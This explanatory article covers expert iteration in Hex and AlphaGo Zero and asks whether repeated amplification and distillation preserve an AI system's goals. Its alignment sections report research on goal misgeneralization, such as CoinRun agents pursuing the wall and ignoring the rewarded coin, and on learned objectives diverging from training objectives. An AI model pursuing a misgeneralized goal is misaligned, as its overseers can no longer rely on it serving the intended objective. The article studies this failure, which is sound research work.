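# Expert iteration in game-playing systems: what it shows about growth in capability and about keeping goals fixed

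## Amplification, distillation and where a game-playing system keeps its goal

Expert iteration is a method of training computer programs to make good decisions, most often in board games, in which a slow process and a fast one improve each other in turn. The slow process searches through possible continuations of the game. The fast one is a neural network that picks a move in a single pass. Designers train the network to copy the search's choices, put the improved network back inside the search, and repeat. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced the method under that name and tested it on the board game Hex. Later that year, the AI laboratory DeepMind used a closely related method to build AlphaGo Zero, which began by playing random moves and became arguably the strongest Go player in history, according to Silver and Hassabis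 (2017) in *AlphaGo Zero*.

That rise made AlphaGo Zero a favourite example in AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend. The hope is that a similar loop could make an AI system far more capable without changing its goals. Gaining capability and keeping goals fixed are separate achievements, though, and games provide much more evidence about the first.

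### A player who learns to see the answer

Anthony and colleagues start from a picture of human study in which analysis improves intuition, and better intuition guides better analysis. Suppose a club chess player's first instinct in an exercise is to take a pawn. After twenty minutes of working through her moves and the likely replies, she finds that taking it loses a piece and that a quiet rook move wins. She studies a few hundred positions of the same type over the winter, and by spring she sees the rook move at a glance. She now spends her twenty minutes on lines she would never have reached before.

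Her glance is a policy, a rule giving the probability of each action in each situation. It is written π(a|s), where s is the situation and a is the action. If she would take the pawn seven times out of ten, π = 0.7 for that capture. Her feeling that White stands better is a value estimate, a learned prediction of the final result from a given position. The twenty minutes are amplification, the use of extra computation to get a better decision than the model gives in one pass. The winter of exercises is distillation, the training of a fast model to reproduce the outputs of a slower or larger process. In expert iteration, a tree search called the "expert" usually does the amplifying, and a neural network called the "apprentice" learns from it. In self-play, a program makes its own practice games by playing both sides. A network that picks moves without search, as she does in a five-minute game,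 is called the raw network.

The comparison fails in one respect, because she wanted to win before she opened the book and the exercises didn't change that. A network with random starting weights has no preference for winning over losing. Any such preference in its play came from training, so it makes sense to ask exactly what the training produced.

In tree search, the current position is the root of a tree and each legal move is a branch. The tree for chess or Go is far too big to follow to the end, so Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) explores it by repeated simulation. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the version used in AlphaGo Zero. Each simulation starts at the root and, at every position, follows the move with the highest Q + U. Q is the average evaluation that earlier simulations found beyond that move. U is a bonus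 that grows with the probability the network's policy gives the move and shrinks as the search visits the move more often. When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network estimates its value, and the program includes that estimate in the average for every move along the path. After 1,600 simulations, the program gives the most weight to the moves it visited most.

Those moves are usually much stronger than the raw network's, which is why Silver and colleagues call the search a "policy improvement operator", meaning any procedure that takes a policy and returns a better one by the measure in use. "Better" has no meaning here until someone supplies that measure. Earlier versions of AlphaGo also searched. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* explained that the new part was using the results of the search, and later of the game,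 to improve the estimates that guide the next search.

Researchers usually report progress as an Elo rating, which depends only on who beat whom. A 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Each 200 points roughly triples the odds of winning, so a 400-point lead means winning roughly 90%.

### Two claims

The capability claim is that repeated rounds of amplification and distillation produce a stronger player, by the measure in use, than the one they started from. The goal-preservation claim is that the later, more capable system pursues the same ends as the earlier one, including in situations it was not trained on. A rising Elo curve is direct evidence for the capability claim but very weak evidence for goal preservation, because a rating is a single measure and a system can fail in two ways, by lacking capability or by pursuing different ends.

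AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, a short post on the AI Alignment Forum, distinguishes a Go program's capability from its alignment. (IDA is iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal to use this kind of loop for alignment.) A program can be well aligned but weak, in that its play makes most sense as an attempt to win, yet it loses to moderate opponents. It can also be capable but badly aligned. Suppose a powerful tree search uses a value network that rates positions more or less arbitrarily, say by how symmetrical the black stones look. The program will steer games towards symmetry with great skill, but it will lose most of them and have a beginner's rating.

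AlexMennen thinks a milder form of this could happen inside AlphaGo Zero itself. If the network overrates a bad position, the search will favor moves that lead to it. But the search also evaluates later positions, and when these turn out worse than predicted, it corrects the rating. On this account, search improves both capability and alignment, while distillation reduces both slightly because the copy is imperfect. The program's success is taken to show that the gains outweigh the losses.

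That last step is hard to fault when applied to the ability to win, but applying it to goals relies on an assumption the post does not emphasize. Looking further ahead helps only if the later evaluations are more trustworthy than the earlier ones. In Go they are, because the rules, not the network, determine the result at the end of the game. Each round therefore corrects the learned parts using a result they do not determine, which is called grounding. The symmetry-seeking program gets no such correction, so a longer search just finds more symmetry.

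### Three things called the goal

Most people, asked for AlphaGo Zero's goal, would answer "to win at Go". The phrase covers three things, and they sit in different places.

One is the scoring rule. It is ordinary code outside the network that returns +1 or −1 for a finished game, and training does not change it. It still reflects human decisions. Silver and colleagues used Tromp-Taylor scoring in training, a formal version of the rules, because the scoring conventions that people use are not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries. For matches and evaluations they used Chinese rules. So even in Go, the training objective differed slightly from the one used in matches, though it was evidently close enough.

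The learned value estimate is another candidate for where the system keeps its goal. Training moves it towards the scoring rule by shrinking the squared error (z − v)², where z is the actual winner of a self-play game and v is the network's prediction. During play the search mostly follows v, since a simulation that stops twenty moves deep has no winner yet. The estimate and the scoring rule can disagree. In March 2016 an earlier AlphaGo was playing its fourth game against the champion Lee Sedol, who made a surprising move at 78. *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (WGBH, 2016) quoted Demis Hassabis, the head of the AlphaGo team, who had tweeted that the program "thought" it was doing well. He then explained that he only meant the output of the value network, which was around 70% at move 79 and dived at move 87. The scoring rule was the same throughout, but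 the value estimate guiding the search was badly off for eight moves, and AlphaGo lost the game.

A less famous case comes from AlphaGo Zero's training, where the program resigned self-play games to save computation when the search's evaluation fell below a threshold. In those games, a learned estimate decided who had won. To check how often this was wrong, Silver and colleagues let 10% of self-play games run to the end, counted how often the program would have resigned a game it could have won, and set the threshold to keep that share below 5%. They could measure the error from this small exception to scoring games by the rules only because they had those rules to score the finished games.

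The remaining candidate is the end that the system's behaviour serves, especially in unfamiliar situations. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call this the behavioral objective. It is what the system appears to be optimizing, or more formally, what a perfect method for inferring goals from behaviour would recover. They contrast it with the base objective, the criterion training uses to select among networks. They note that even a bottle cap has a behavioral objective, which is to behave like a bottle cap. Training checks only a network's outputs in training situations. If every door in a set of training mazes is red, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical scores, so the reward alone does not determine which one the network will follow when the doors are blue.

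Go programs are a special case because their designers wrote the search by hand and used learning only to guide it. Hubinger and colleagues think that building in the search and training a model directly to predict the base objective could remove some sources of mismatch. They add that the training data still doesn't fully determine what the model predicts outside that data. Many different value functions give the same values for every position that self-play produced but different values for positions it never reached.

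### A coin, a wall and a direction

The clearest example of how all three can differ comes from a video game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, in which a character starts at the left of a level and gets past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agents received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right, against a wall. When the experimenters then put it in random places, the agents still dodged the obstacles competently but generally ran straight past the coin to the end of the level.

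The reward was for reaching the coin, but the value estimate tracked the wall at the end of the level. The experimenters compared the network's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. To test whether the agent was heading for the wall, they made the wall permeable. An agent that followed its own value estimate should have stopped there, or turned back after passing through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right, which fitted "move right" rather than the value estimate.

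These agents were trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, without expert iteration or tree search, which limits how far the result carries over. A CoinRun agent does not use its value estimate while playing, whereas AlphaGo Zero's search uses its own constantly, which ought to keep its behaviour closer to the estimate. The raw network is more like the CoinRun agent, because it acts on what it learned through distillation with no search to correct it.

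The agents went for the coin far more reliably when it was placed randomly in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for agents to find it anywhere. The reward rule was the same in every version, but repeatedly applying the right rule corrects only the mistakes that the training situations expose.

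Telling a wrong goal from weak play is harder than the CoinRun example suggests. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero focused greedily on capturing stones, as human beginners do. It may have been pursuing captures as a proxy for winning, which later training removed, or it may have already been aiming to win and playing badly. Its results at that stage fit both explanations. Langosco and colleagues offer a formal test. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new setting while its trajectories τ are, on average, more probable under a mixture of reward-seeking agents than under a mixture of unoptimized "devices" (p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)). In a tiny gridworld, the test successfully distinguished the two. It gave a probability of 0.9999 of being an agent to a policy that walked to the goal's old location, and 0.07 to one that got stuck when its starting point moved.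 They concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments, so the test can't be used for Go.

### Why capability alone would not be enough

Suppose a developer used such a loop on a general AI system, with each amplified version training its successor. If capability grew as claimed but the system's goals were not preserved, each round would increase the power of a system whose goals had changed. Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, proposed AlphaGo Zero as a model for doing this safely. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, developed a training method closely related to expert iteration for tasks whose objectives are complex or hard to specify.

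In a 2018 exchange published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued this point against Christiano. He thought AlphaGo's alignment came from the "crisp formal loss function" at the end of the search. He then imagined a Go network whose moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. A second network is trained to jump straight to the state the original reaches after 100 steps, then runs for 200 more, and the process repeats without any outside measure of winning. Even if the original was trying to win, that doesn't guarantee that the result still is, because the procedure relies only on the network's own evaluations and can't detect whether running longer has stopped improving the moves. Christiano accepted that amplification cannot do better than letting the original think without a time limit. He did not find the objection strong, since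 he expected human thinkers to converge on good enough answers. Real Go does provide an outside measure of winning, because even two players moving at random eventually finish a game with a winner.

A result from games can therefore be solid evidence of growing capability and hardly any evidence about goals. Four questions help to tell which:

1. Who supplies the objective? In Go it is the rulebook and the programmers who coded it. In other settings it may be a human judge, a learned imitation of the judge, or the system's own earlier opinion.
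2. Does anything apply that objective again in each round? A rule that scores every new batch of games can catch errors that one network passed to the next. An objective that shaped only the starting network cannot.
3. What did the experimenters measure? Usually it is wins against a particular set of opponents, often other versions of the same program.
4. What did they not measure? The likeliest gaps are play in positions that training never produced, and play after someone has changed the rule or the board.

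## Expert iteration in Hex

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a diamond-shaped grid of hexagonal cells. Black wins by connecting the top and bottom edges with an unbroken chain of stones, and White wins by connecting the left and right edges. A full board always contains exactly one winning chain, so no game ends in a draw. Anthony and colleagues chose Hex because its strategy is hard in some of the same ways as Go's, but a program needs very little computation to play out a game and find the winner. All their experiments used a 9 × 9 board, which is smaller than the boards used in most tournaments.

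### The loop

The published algorithm, Algorithm 1, is eight lines long. The first two lines set up a starting apprentice, π̂₀, and build an expert, π*₀, around it. (A hat marks the network and a star marks the search.) The other lines are a loop, and round i has four steps:

1. The previous apprentice, π̂ᵢ₋₁, plays games against itself, and the program collects positions from those games.
2. The previous expert, π*ᵢ₋₁, searches from each position and labels it with something to imitate, such as the move it would play.
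3. Training on these labelled positions produces a new apprentice, π̂ᵢ.
4. The program puts the new apprentice inside the search, which gives a new expert, π*ᵢ.

Step 2 takes nearly all the time. In a draft of the paper from May 2017, it accounted for 98% of the run.

Any objective the system has must come from inside the expert, because none of the steps in the loop specifies winning as the goal. If the expert searched for losing moves, the same loop would train a player that tried to lose.

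The gap in strength between an apprentice and the expert built on it limits how much the next apprentice can gain. The actual gain depends on how much of that gap the next apprentice closes by imitating the expert. If search adds 400 Elo and the new apprentice captures three quarters of it, the round gains 300 Elo. Progress stops if search adds no strength or if imitation captures none of it.

In a follow-up paper, *Policy Gradient Search* (2019), Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues measured how much tree search added to networks from three stages of a 450-epoch training run. The gain fell from 481 Elo at epoch 10 to 244 at epoch 230 and 171 at the end. They also ran the whole loop with three different experts. The weakest was a plain Monte Carlo search, which does not adapt its simulations as it goes. In direct tests it was roughly 85 Elo behind full tree search on average, but the apprentices'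 differences in strength compounded over training because each learned repeatedly from a better or worse expert.

### What the apprentice copies

The obvious thing to imitate is the move the search finally plays. If a* is that move, the loss at position s is

L_CAT = −log π(a*|s)

where CAT stands for "chosen-action target". Anthony and colleagues proposed copying the search's visit proportions instead, which they called the "tree-policy target":

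L_TPT = −Σₐ [n(s,a)/n(s)] log π(a|s)

Here n(s,a) is the number of simulations that went through move a, and n(s) is the total, which was 10,000 in their experiments.

The difference matters most when two moves are about equally good. Suppose the search gives 5,100 simulations to one move and 4,900 to another, and the network assigns 10% probability to the first and 90% to the second. The chosen-action loss is 2.30, the same as if the second move were a blunder, while the tree-policy loss is 1.23. If the search had split its simulations 9,500 to 500, the chosen-action loss would still be 2.30, but the tree-policy loss would be 2.19. Training on visit proportions therefore pushes the network to be accurate where the choice between moves matters. The proportions also carry information about moves that the current expert never plays, which is useful because the next expert will rely on the network's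 probabilities for every legal move.

Networks trained on the two targets predicted the search's move with accuracies within one percentage point of each other. Yet the tree-policy network was 50 ± 13 Elo stronger, which means winning about 57% of games. In the May draft, that figure was 93%. In the published version's tests, each network now plays its most likely move, because the two targets can otherwise make one network play more randomly than the other. This change may be why the advantage shrank, and the 50 Elo figure is the more reliable one.

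### Imitating a fixed teacher

Before running the full loop, Anthony and colleagues checked that a network could match an ordinary tree search. In an earlier attempt on Atari video games, the network had fallen well short of the search it was trained to imitate, even with 800,000 examples. The Hex test began with 100,000 positions from games played by a shortened search, with only one position taken from each game to avoid near-duplicates.

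Those positions are flawed as training material because a search reaches them. Once the network makes a mistake of its own, it may face positions unlike any in its training. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how a learner that errs with probability ε in the expert's situations can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps when it acts for itself. With a 1% error rate and 40 moves, that is up to 16 mistakes.

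Their remedy is called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The learner acts, the expert labels the situations the learner got into, and the program adds these to all the earlier data and trains again. After enough rounds, one of the resulting policies satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε + a constant

where J is total cost, ε is now the error rate on the situations the learners reached, and u is the most that one departure from the expert can add to later costs. If the expert can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes, u is small and errors grow in proportion to T. With u = 1, the example above gives 0.4 in place of 16, plus the constant. If one slip can ruin everything after it, u may be as large as T and the advantage disappears.

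Training on three more batches of 100,000 positions, gathered in this way, made the Hex network 120 Elo stronger. It then won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from, too close to half to tell which was better. The network chose each move in a single pass, while the search ran 10,000 simulations per move.

The online version of expert iteration keeps its old data and adds to it each round. Without the step that improves the expert, it is DAgger. DAgger's guarantee compares the learner only with its expert, so a learner that accurately copies a bad expert still satisfies it. The guarantee also assumes that the expert stays the same, so it does not limit how errors might accumulate as the expert changes over many rounds.

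### Putting the network back into the search

The improved expert is the same tree search with an extra term. Ordinary search picks moves by a score called UCT, the average result of a move so far plus a bonus for moves it has rarely tried. Anthony and colleagues added the apprentice's opinion:

UCT(s,a) + w · π̂(a|s) / (n(s,a) + 1)

The weight w is 100, so a move that the network gives a probability of 0.3 has a bonus of 3 after nine visits, far more than any difference in win rates. After 999 visits the bonus is 0.03, and the simulation results largely determine which move the search tries next. The network therefore guides the early search but has little influence on moves that have had many visits.

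The guided search won 97% of games against the unguided one, a lead of about 600 Elo. Consulting the network halved the guided search's speed, but this matters little to the comparison, since doubling the unguided search's simulations gave it only a 56% win rate. The next apprentice can learn from the guided search's stronger play.

### Where the winner comes in

The program applies the rules of Hex during these simulations. When a simulation leaves the part of the tree already explored, the program plays random legal moves until one side has connected its edges, then credits the result to every move along the path. The rules determine the winner of each simulated game, so a search of 10,000 simulations applies the objective 10,000 times, and the average result in the UCT score comes from finished games.

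This is grounding in the sense introduced earlier. If an apprentice came to favor long chains that led nowhere, those chains would lose most of the random games, and the next apprentice would copy the corrected proportions. The correction is noisy because random play is a crude test of a position.

Later experiments added a value network, which learns from the result z, equal to 1 for a win and 0 for a loss:

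L_V = −z log V(s) − (1 − z) log[1 − V(s)]

V was trained on the results of games between apprentices, because playing enough games between experts would have taken too much computation. It therefore estimates how often the apprentice would win from a position, which may differ from how often the expert would. The search combined this estimate with random playouts. AlphaGo Zero, an independently developed version of the method, used no playouts.

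The designers also helped the network represent the objective by using four of its six input channels to mark stones already connected to a particular edge of the board. Anthony and colleagues fairly describe the system as learning without game-specific knowledge beyond the rules, but these inputs encode the rules in a convenient form.

So the objective never had to survive inside a network from one round to the next. The program supplied it again in every search.

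### How much stronger the players became

Anthony and colleagues compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method in which a network plays complete games without search and is trained to make the moves from won games more likely. Both methods started from the network that had matched its teacher. Over five runs each, expert iteration learned stronger policies faster and improved steadily. Its online form did better than a batch form that generated new data each round. In the May draft, the online form won 84.4% of games against the best REINFORCE network.

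Both methods learned from who won, so a better objective cannot explain the difference. A blog post on the work, *Learning From Scratch by Thinking Fast and Slow*, attributes it to the search. Tree search recommends a move only after failing to find a good reply to it, so the move has held up against many possible opponents. In ordinary self-play, a move only has to beat the network's current opponent.

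A longer run generated about 550,000 positions with a policy network alone, then about 7.4 million more with the value network added. In the clearest sign of growth, later apprentices, playing without any search, comfortably beat full experts from earlier in the run. A network trained to imitate one fixed teacher would not be expected to surpass it by so much.

The outside opponent was MoHex, versions of which had won every Computer Games Olympiad tournament in Hex since 2009. The final system used 10,000 iterations per move in every match. Anthony and colleagues report that it won 75.3% of games when MoHex also used 10,000 iterations and 59.3% when MoHex used 100,000. It won 55.6% when MoHex had four seconds per move and its endgame solver switched on. The match at 100,000 iterations had 162 games, with the system playing each side of all 81 openings once. If the four-second match was as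 long, 55.6% means 90 wins, which a player could get against an equal opponent with a little luck.

The opponent was MoHex 1.0, though an earlier version of the paper called it MoHex 2.0 because out-of-date documentation had misled the team. Version 2.0 is about 250 Elo stronger on an 11 × 11 board. Anthony and colleagues tested agents against version 2.0 in their 2019 follow-up, on a 9 × 9 board. An agent trained from scratch with a new search method won by 375 games to 273, while the one trained with plain Monte Carlo search lost by 540 to 108.

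Ratings against other programs don't measure how far a player is from perfect play, but this can be measured on Hex boards up to 9 × 9, where a version of MoHex plays perfectly. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. The best were on par with that version of MoHex. Jones also measured how far distillation can replace amplification, and found that ten times more computation in training allowed about fifteen times less search during play at the same strength.

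### Strength was the only test

In 2017, Anthony and colleagues measured only playing strength and how well the networks predicted the search's moves. They did not change the rules after training or look for unusual positions in which a strong player might go wrong.

Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, examined Jones's best 9 × 9 agent. They built boards that a player could win only by using a known pattern, such as the "bridge", in which two stones have two ways of connecting and the opponent can block only one. During training, the full search began passing these tests before the raw network did. Play also improved before the researchers could detect the patterns in the network's internal activity. These results fit the idea that search discovers a technique and distillation then trains the network to use it, though the study did not test for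 cause and effect.

Lovering and colleagues also tested "dead" cells, where a stone of either color cannot affect the result, and captured cells, which a player can make dead. Neither is worth filling, but at the end of training the agent still wasted moves on such cells in 25% of the tests. They suggest that the agent may have no reason to avoid these moves when they do not change the outcome. The scoring rule records only who won, so a wasted move in a won game does not lower the agent's score or its Elo rating, though a human teacher would call it bad Hex.

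## AlphaGo Zero: from random play to superhuman Go

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a 19 × 19 grid. They capture enemy stones by surrounding them, and the game ends when both players pass. Each player scores one point for every intersection they occupy or surround. White also receives a bonus called komi, usually 7.5 points, for moving second, and the higher score wins. A player has up to 362 choices on each turn, counting the pass, compared with at most 81 in the Hex experiments.

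Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero on Go, a larger game than Hex, with the same kind of loop, but changed how the search evaluates positions. Every simulation in the original Hex search ended in a finished game, while most of AlphaGo Zero's end with the network's estimate of who will win. The rules of the game therefore affect its training in fewer ways.

### One network with two outputs

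AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network f with adjustable weights θ. From a position s it computes

(p, v) = f_θ(s)

Here p is the policy, a list of 362 probabilities. The value estimate v is a number between −1 and 1 that predicts the winner from the viewpoint of the player about to move. A v of 0.4 corresponds to a 70% chance of winning, and a v of −0.2 to a 40% chance.

The network's input consists of the stones in the current position and the seven before it, plus whose turn it is. It needs the earlier positions because Go forbids certain repetitions. The input does not mark which stones are connected or in danger, whereas the Hex network's input marked connections to the edges. Silver and colleagues list the other knowledge they built in: the rules, the grid shape of the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position does not change who is winning. They dropped the restriction,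 used in all earlier programs, against a program filling its own "eyes", the enclosed empty points that keep a group of stones safe from capture.

### One step of the search

Each simulation follows the move with the highest Q + U, its average value so far plus an exploration bonus. For a move a in a position s, the bonus is

U(s,a) = c · P(s,a) · √(Σ_b N(s,b)) / (1 + N(s,a))

P(s,a) is the network's probability for the move, called the prior, and N(s,a) is the move's visit count. The sum is the total visits to all moves from s, and the constant c sets how much the search explores.

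Suppose there are three moves, the search has tried each once, and c = 1. The square root of the total visit count is √3, or about 1.73, and dividing it by 1 + 1 gives about 0.87. Each move's bonus is therefore about 0.87 times its prior.

| Move | Prior P | Visits N | Average value Q | Bonus U | Q + U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 1 | −0.2 | 0.52 | 0.32 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.66 |
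| C | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

The network's first choice was A, but A's one trial went badly and B's went well, so the next simulation follows B. If c had been 5, the bonuses would have been five times larger and A would have stayed ahead, 2.40 to 1.70. Silver and colleagues did not publish their constant. In *ELF OpenGo*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the system at Facebook and tried values of 0.5, 1.5 and 5. They got the strongest player with 1.5, and B would also win here with that value.

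If the new simulation through B reaches a position worth −0.2 to the player choosing the move, B's average falls from 0.4 to 0.1. The three scores become 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10, and the search goes back to A. A single evaluation that is too high can therefore redirect the search for a while, but its effect fades if further simulations return lower values.

### From visit counts to the next network

If the averages settled at −0.2, 0.4 and 0, the formula would split 1,600 simulations into roughly 38 for A, 1,553 for B and 9 for C. Dividing by the total gives search probabilities π of 2.4%, 97.0% and 0.6%, compared with the 60%, 30% and 10% the network had proposed. The search probabilities are the improved policy, which the next network is trained to reproduce.

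The program also needs varied games to learn from. For the first 30 moves of a self-play game, it picks each move at random, with probability proportional to the number of times the search visited it. After that, it plays the most visited move. It also mixes random noise into the priors at the root of the tree, with a weight of 25%, so that the search can try moves to which the network assigns almost no probability. The search can still reject such a move if it turns out badly.

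Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

where this c is a different constant, equal to 0.0001. The first term compares the value estimate with the winner z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. With v = 0.2, a loss costs 1.44 and a win 0.64. The second term is the same "tree-policy" loss that Anthony and colleagues used in Hex. In the example it starts at 1.19 and can fall to 0.15, which it reaches when p equals π. The third term penalizes large weights, to discourage the network from memorizing its training data.

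Only the first term includes the game's result, so what the policy learns to pursue depends on the values that guided the search. Those values come from v, which is trained on games played with the full search rather than games between raw networks, as in Hex.

Three processes run in parallel. One generates self-play games in batches of 25,000, another trains the network on positions from the latest 500,000 games, and the third tests new versions of the network against the current best.

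### Three days, then forty

Silver and colleagues started AlphaGo Zero's first training run from random weights and let it continue for about three days without human intervention. The program played 4.9 million games against itself, taking about 0.4 seconds per move. After 36 hours it had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat Lee Sedol in 2016, which had taken several months to train. After 72 hours it played AlphaGo Lee under the time limits used against Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero ran on 4 of Google's TPU chips, compared with 48 for AlphaGo Lee, and won 100–0. That score makes a true win rate below 97% unlikely and suggests a lead of at least 600 Elo.

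A second run used a network about twice as deep and lasted 40 days and 29 million games. Silver and colleagues then held a tournament with five seconds per move. The tournament included AlphaGo Fan, which had beaten the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, and AlphaGo Master, which had won 60–0 online against top professionals in January 2017.

| Player | Initial training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
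| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | Self-play from random weights | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Human games | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Human games | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's raw network | Self-play from random weights | 3,055 |

AlphaGo Zero also beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11 in a match with two hours per player. The rating gap of 327 predicts about 87 wins, which is close to the actual result.

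A rating of 5,185 is over 1,500 points above the best human players on the scale used in Go, according to the blog post *truth from zero* (2017). However, Silver and colleagues report no games between AlphaGo Zero and people. The comparison relies on older programs that had played people, and on Elo's assumption that strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C. Jones notes that the ratings carry no information in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where this assumption fails. Tian and colleagues' version provides more direct evidence. An early model won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30, who played without a time limit.

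Self-play also tends to inflate ratings. Silver and colleagues included the results against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their calculation because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise have been unrealistically high. Tian and colleagues give two reasons. A model's rating rises whenever it beats its immediate predecessor, even if it has become worse against older models, and comparing models at shorter intervals inflates the rating further. During part of their run, the self-play rating did not show a decline that appeared when they compared each model with all the others.

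This makes it harder to judge Silver and colleagues' statement that learning progressed smoothly. Tian and colleagues also saw a mostly steady rise in self-play Elo, but their models' win rates against fixed opponents fluctuated throughout training. Both projects showed a clear upward trend, but it is much less certain whether each round of the loop improved the player.

### What the gap of 2,130 points means

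Even without search, the network came within 89 Elo points of AlphaGo Fan, which searched using 176 graphics processors. A player 89 points behind should win about 37% of games. Distillation had therefore trained a network to play almost as well as an earlier champion-beating program, using a single pass per move.

Search added 2,130 Elo points to the same network. Taken literally, this means AlphaGo Zero would beat its own raw network about 200,000 times for every loss. Nobody could play enough games to check this, and the figure depends on results against players rated between the two.

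Part of the gap comes from the tournament's longer searches, which the network was never trained to match. Its training targets came from searches lasting about 0.4 seconds, but the tournament allowed five seconds, over twelve times as long. In Tian and colleagues' system, doubling the number of simulations added about 200 Elo even for the final model. At that rate, the extra time would explain about 700 points of the gap, leaving roughly 1,400 for the kind of search used in training. This estimate is rough because it applies one program's rate to another.

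A better network also improves the search built on it, so the remaining gap does not show that distillation failed. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) measures this effect in KataGo, a later open-source Go program. Elo rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of simulations, and the curves for stronger networks were higher but similar in shape to those for weaker ones, so training had improved the raw network without reducing what search could add. KataGo's latest network played like a weak professional without search, and 512 simulations per move added about 1,762 Elo.

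In Hex, the gain from search did shrink, to 171 Elo by the end of one long run. But a 9 × 9 Hex board leaves less room for improvement. Jones found that each increase in the width of a Hex board added about 500 Elo to the gap between random and perfect play. On a larger board, the gain from search may therefore stay large for a long time.

*Derived metrics for the game of Go* (2020) points out that a perfect network would not need search. It also compared the policies of a weaker and a stronger Go network with the results of 100,000-visit searches. The stronger network's probabilities were closer to the search's on average, but its largest disagreements were more extreme. If that pattern is common, it would help explain how a network can copy a search more and more closely and still lose to it almost every time, since one bad move may be enough to lose a game with a hundred or more decisions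 per player.

Ladders are one pattern that the network has difficulty learning. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones diagonally across the board, and a single distant stone can decide whether the chase succeeds. Human beginners learn to read ladders early, but AlphaGo Zero learned to do so only late in training. Tian and colleagues tested their own system on 100 ladder positions throughout training. Its performance fluctuated, and it never fully mastered them. Raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations generally helped, but the system still made mistakes. The researchers suspect that their type of network is poorly suited to ladders and memorizes particular cases instead.

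### How much of the strength came from the loop

To compare learning from self-play with learning from people, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on human games from the KGS Go server and used it in a player with a similar search. This player started out stronger, but the self-taught one overtook it within 24 hours.

The human-trained network still predicted more of the professionals' moves, 54.3% against 49.0% for the self-taught network. The self-taught network was better at predicting who would win the professionals' games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. One sentence in the authors' manuscript states the opposite, but these figures come from its data. In Tian and colleagues' run, agreement with professional moves levelled off at about 46% within the first tenth of training while the program kept getting stronger, so most of its later progress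 did not come from playing more like a professional.

This comparison is the paper's best evidence for the loop itself, because the two players had the same network design and both used search. It is not perfectly controlled, because most of the human games were by amateurs and Silver and colleagues gave the value term much less weight when training on them. A more basic difference is that the human games were a fixed dataset, while each round gave the self-taught network new training targets, produced by an improving search, for positions its own play had reached.

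Changes to the network also greatly improved play. Silver and colleagues trained four designs on the same 2 million games from the end of an earlier AlphaGo Zero run, then paired each with AlphaGo Zero's search. Replacing AlphaGo Lee's type of network with a residual network raised the rating by over 600 Elo. In a residual network, each block of layers adds its output to its input, which makes very deep networks easier to train. Merging the separate policy and value networks into one added around another 600 Elo. The merged network predicted moves slightly less accurately, but it predicted winners better and required less computation.

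The two changes together account for about 1,200 Elo with no extra rounds of training, while the final AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee. All four networks learned from games that the loop had already produced, so the 246-point difference does not measure the loop's contribution. A design that distills better would also give the next search a better starting point, so its advantage could grow over many rounds, as the differences between experts did in Hex.

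Silver and Hassabis gave most of the credit to the change of algorithm. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) credits the residual network, the shared policy and value network, and expert iteration together, and this explanation fits the measurements better.

Later work points to other causes. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) reports that KataGo, using an improved version of the same basic loop, learned 10 times as efficiently as Leela Zero, a public attempt to reproduce DeepMind's method on volunteers' computers. Network size may also have held AlphaGo Zero back. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) notes that AlphaGo Zero improved very little during a long final stretch of training. If the pattern found in the smaller games Connect Four and Pentago also holds for Go, a network up to a hundred times larger could have reached a higher rating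 in the same training time.

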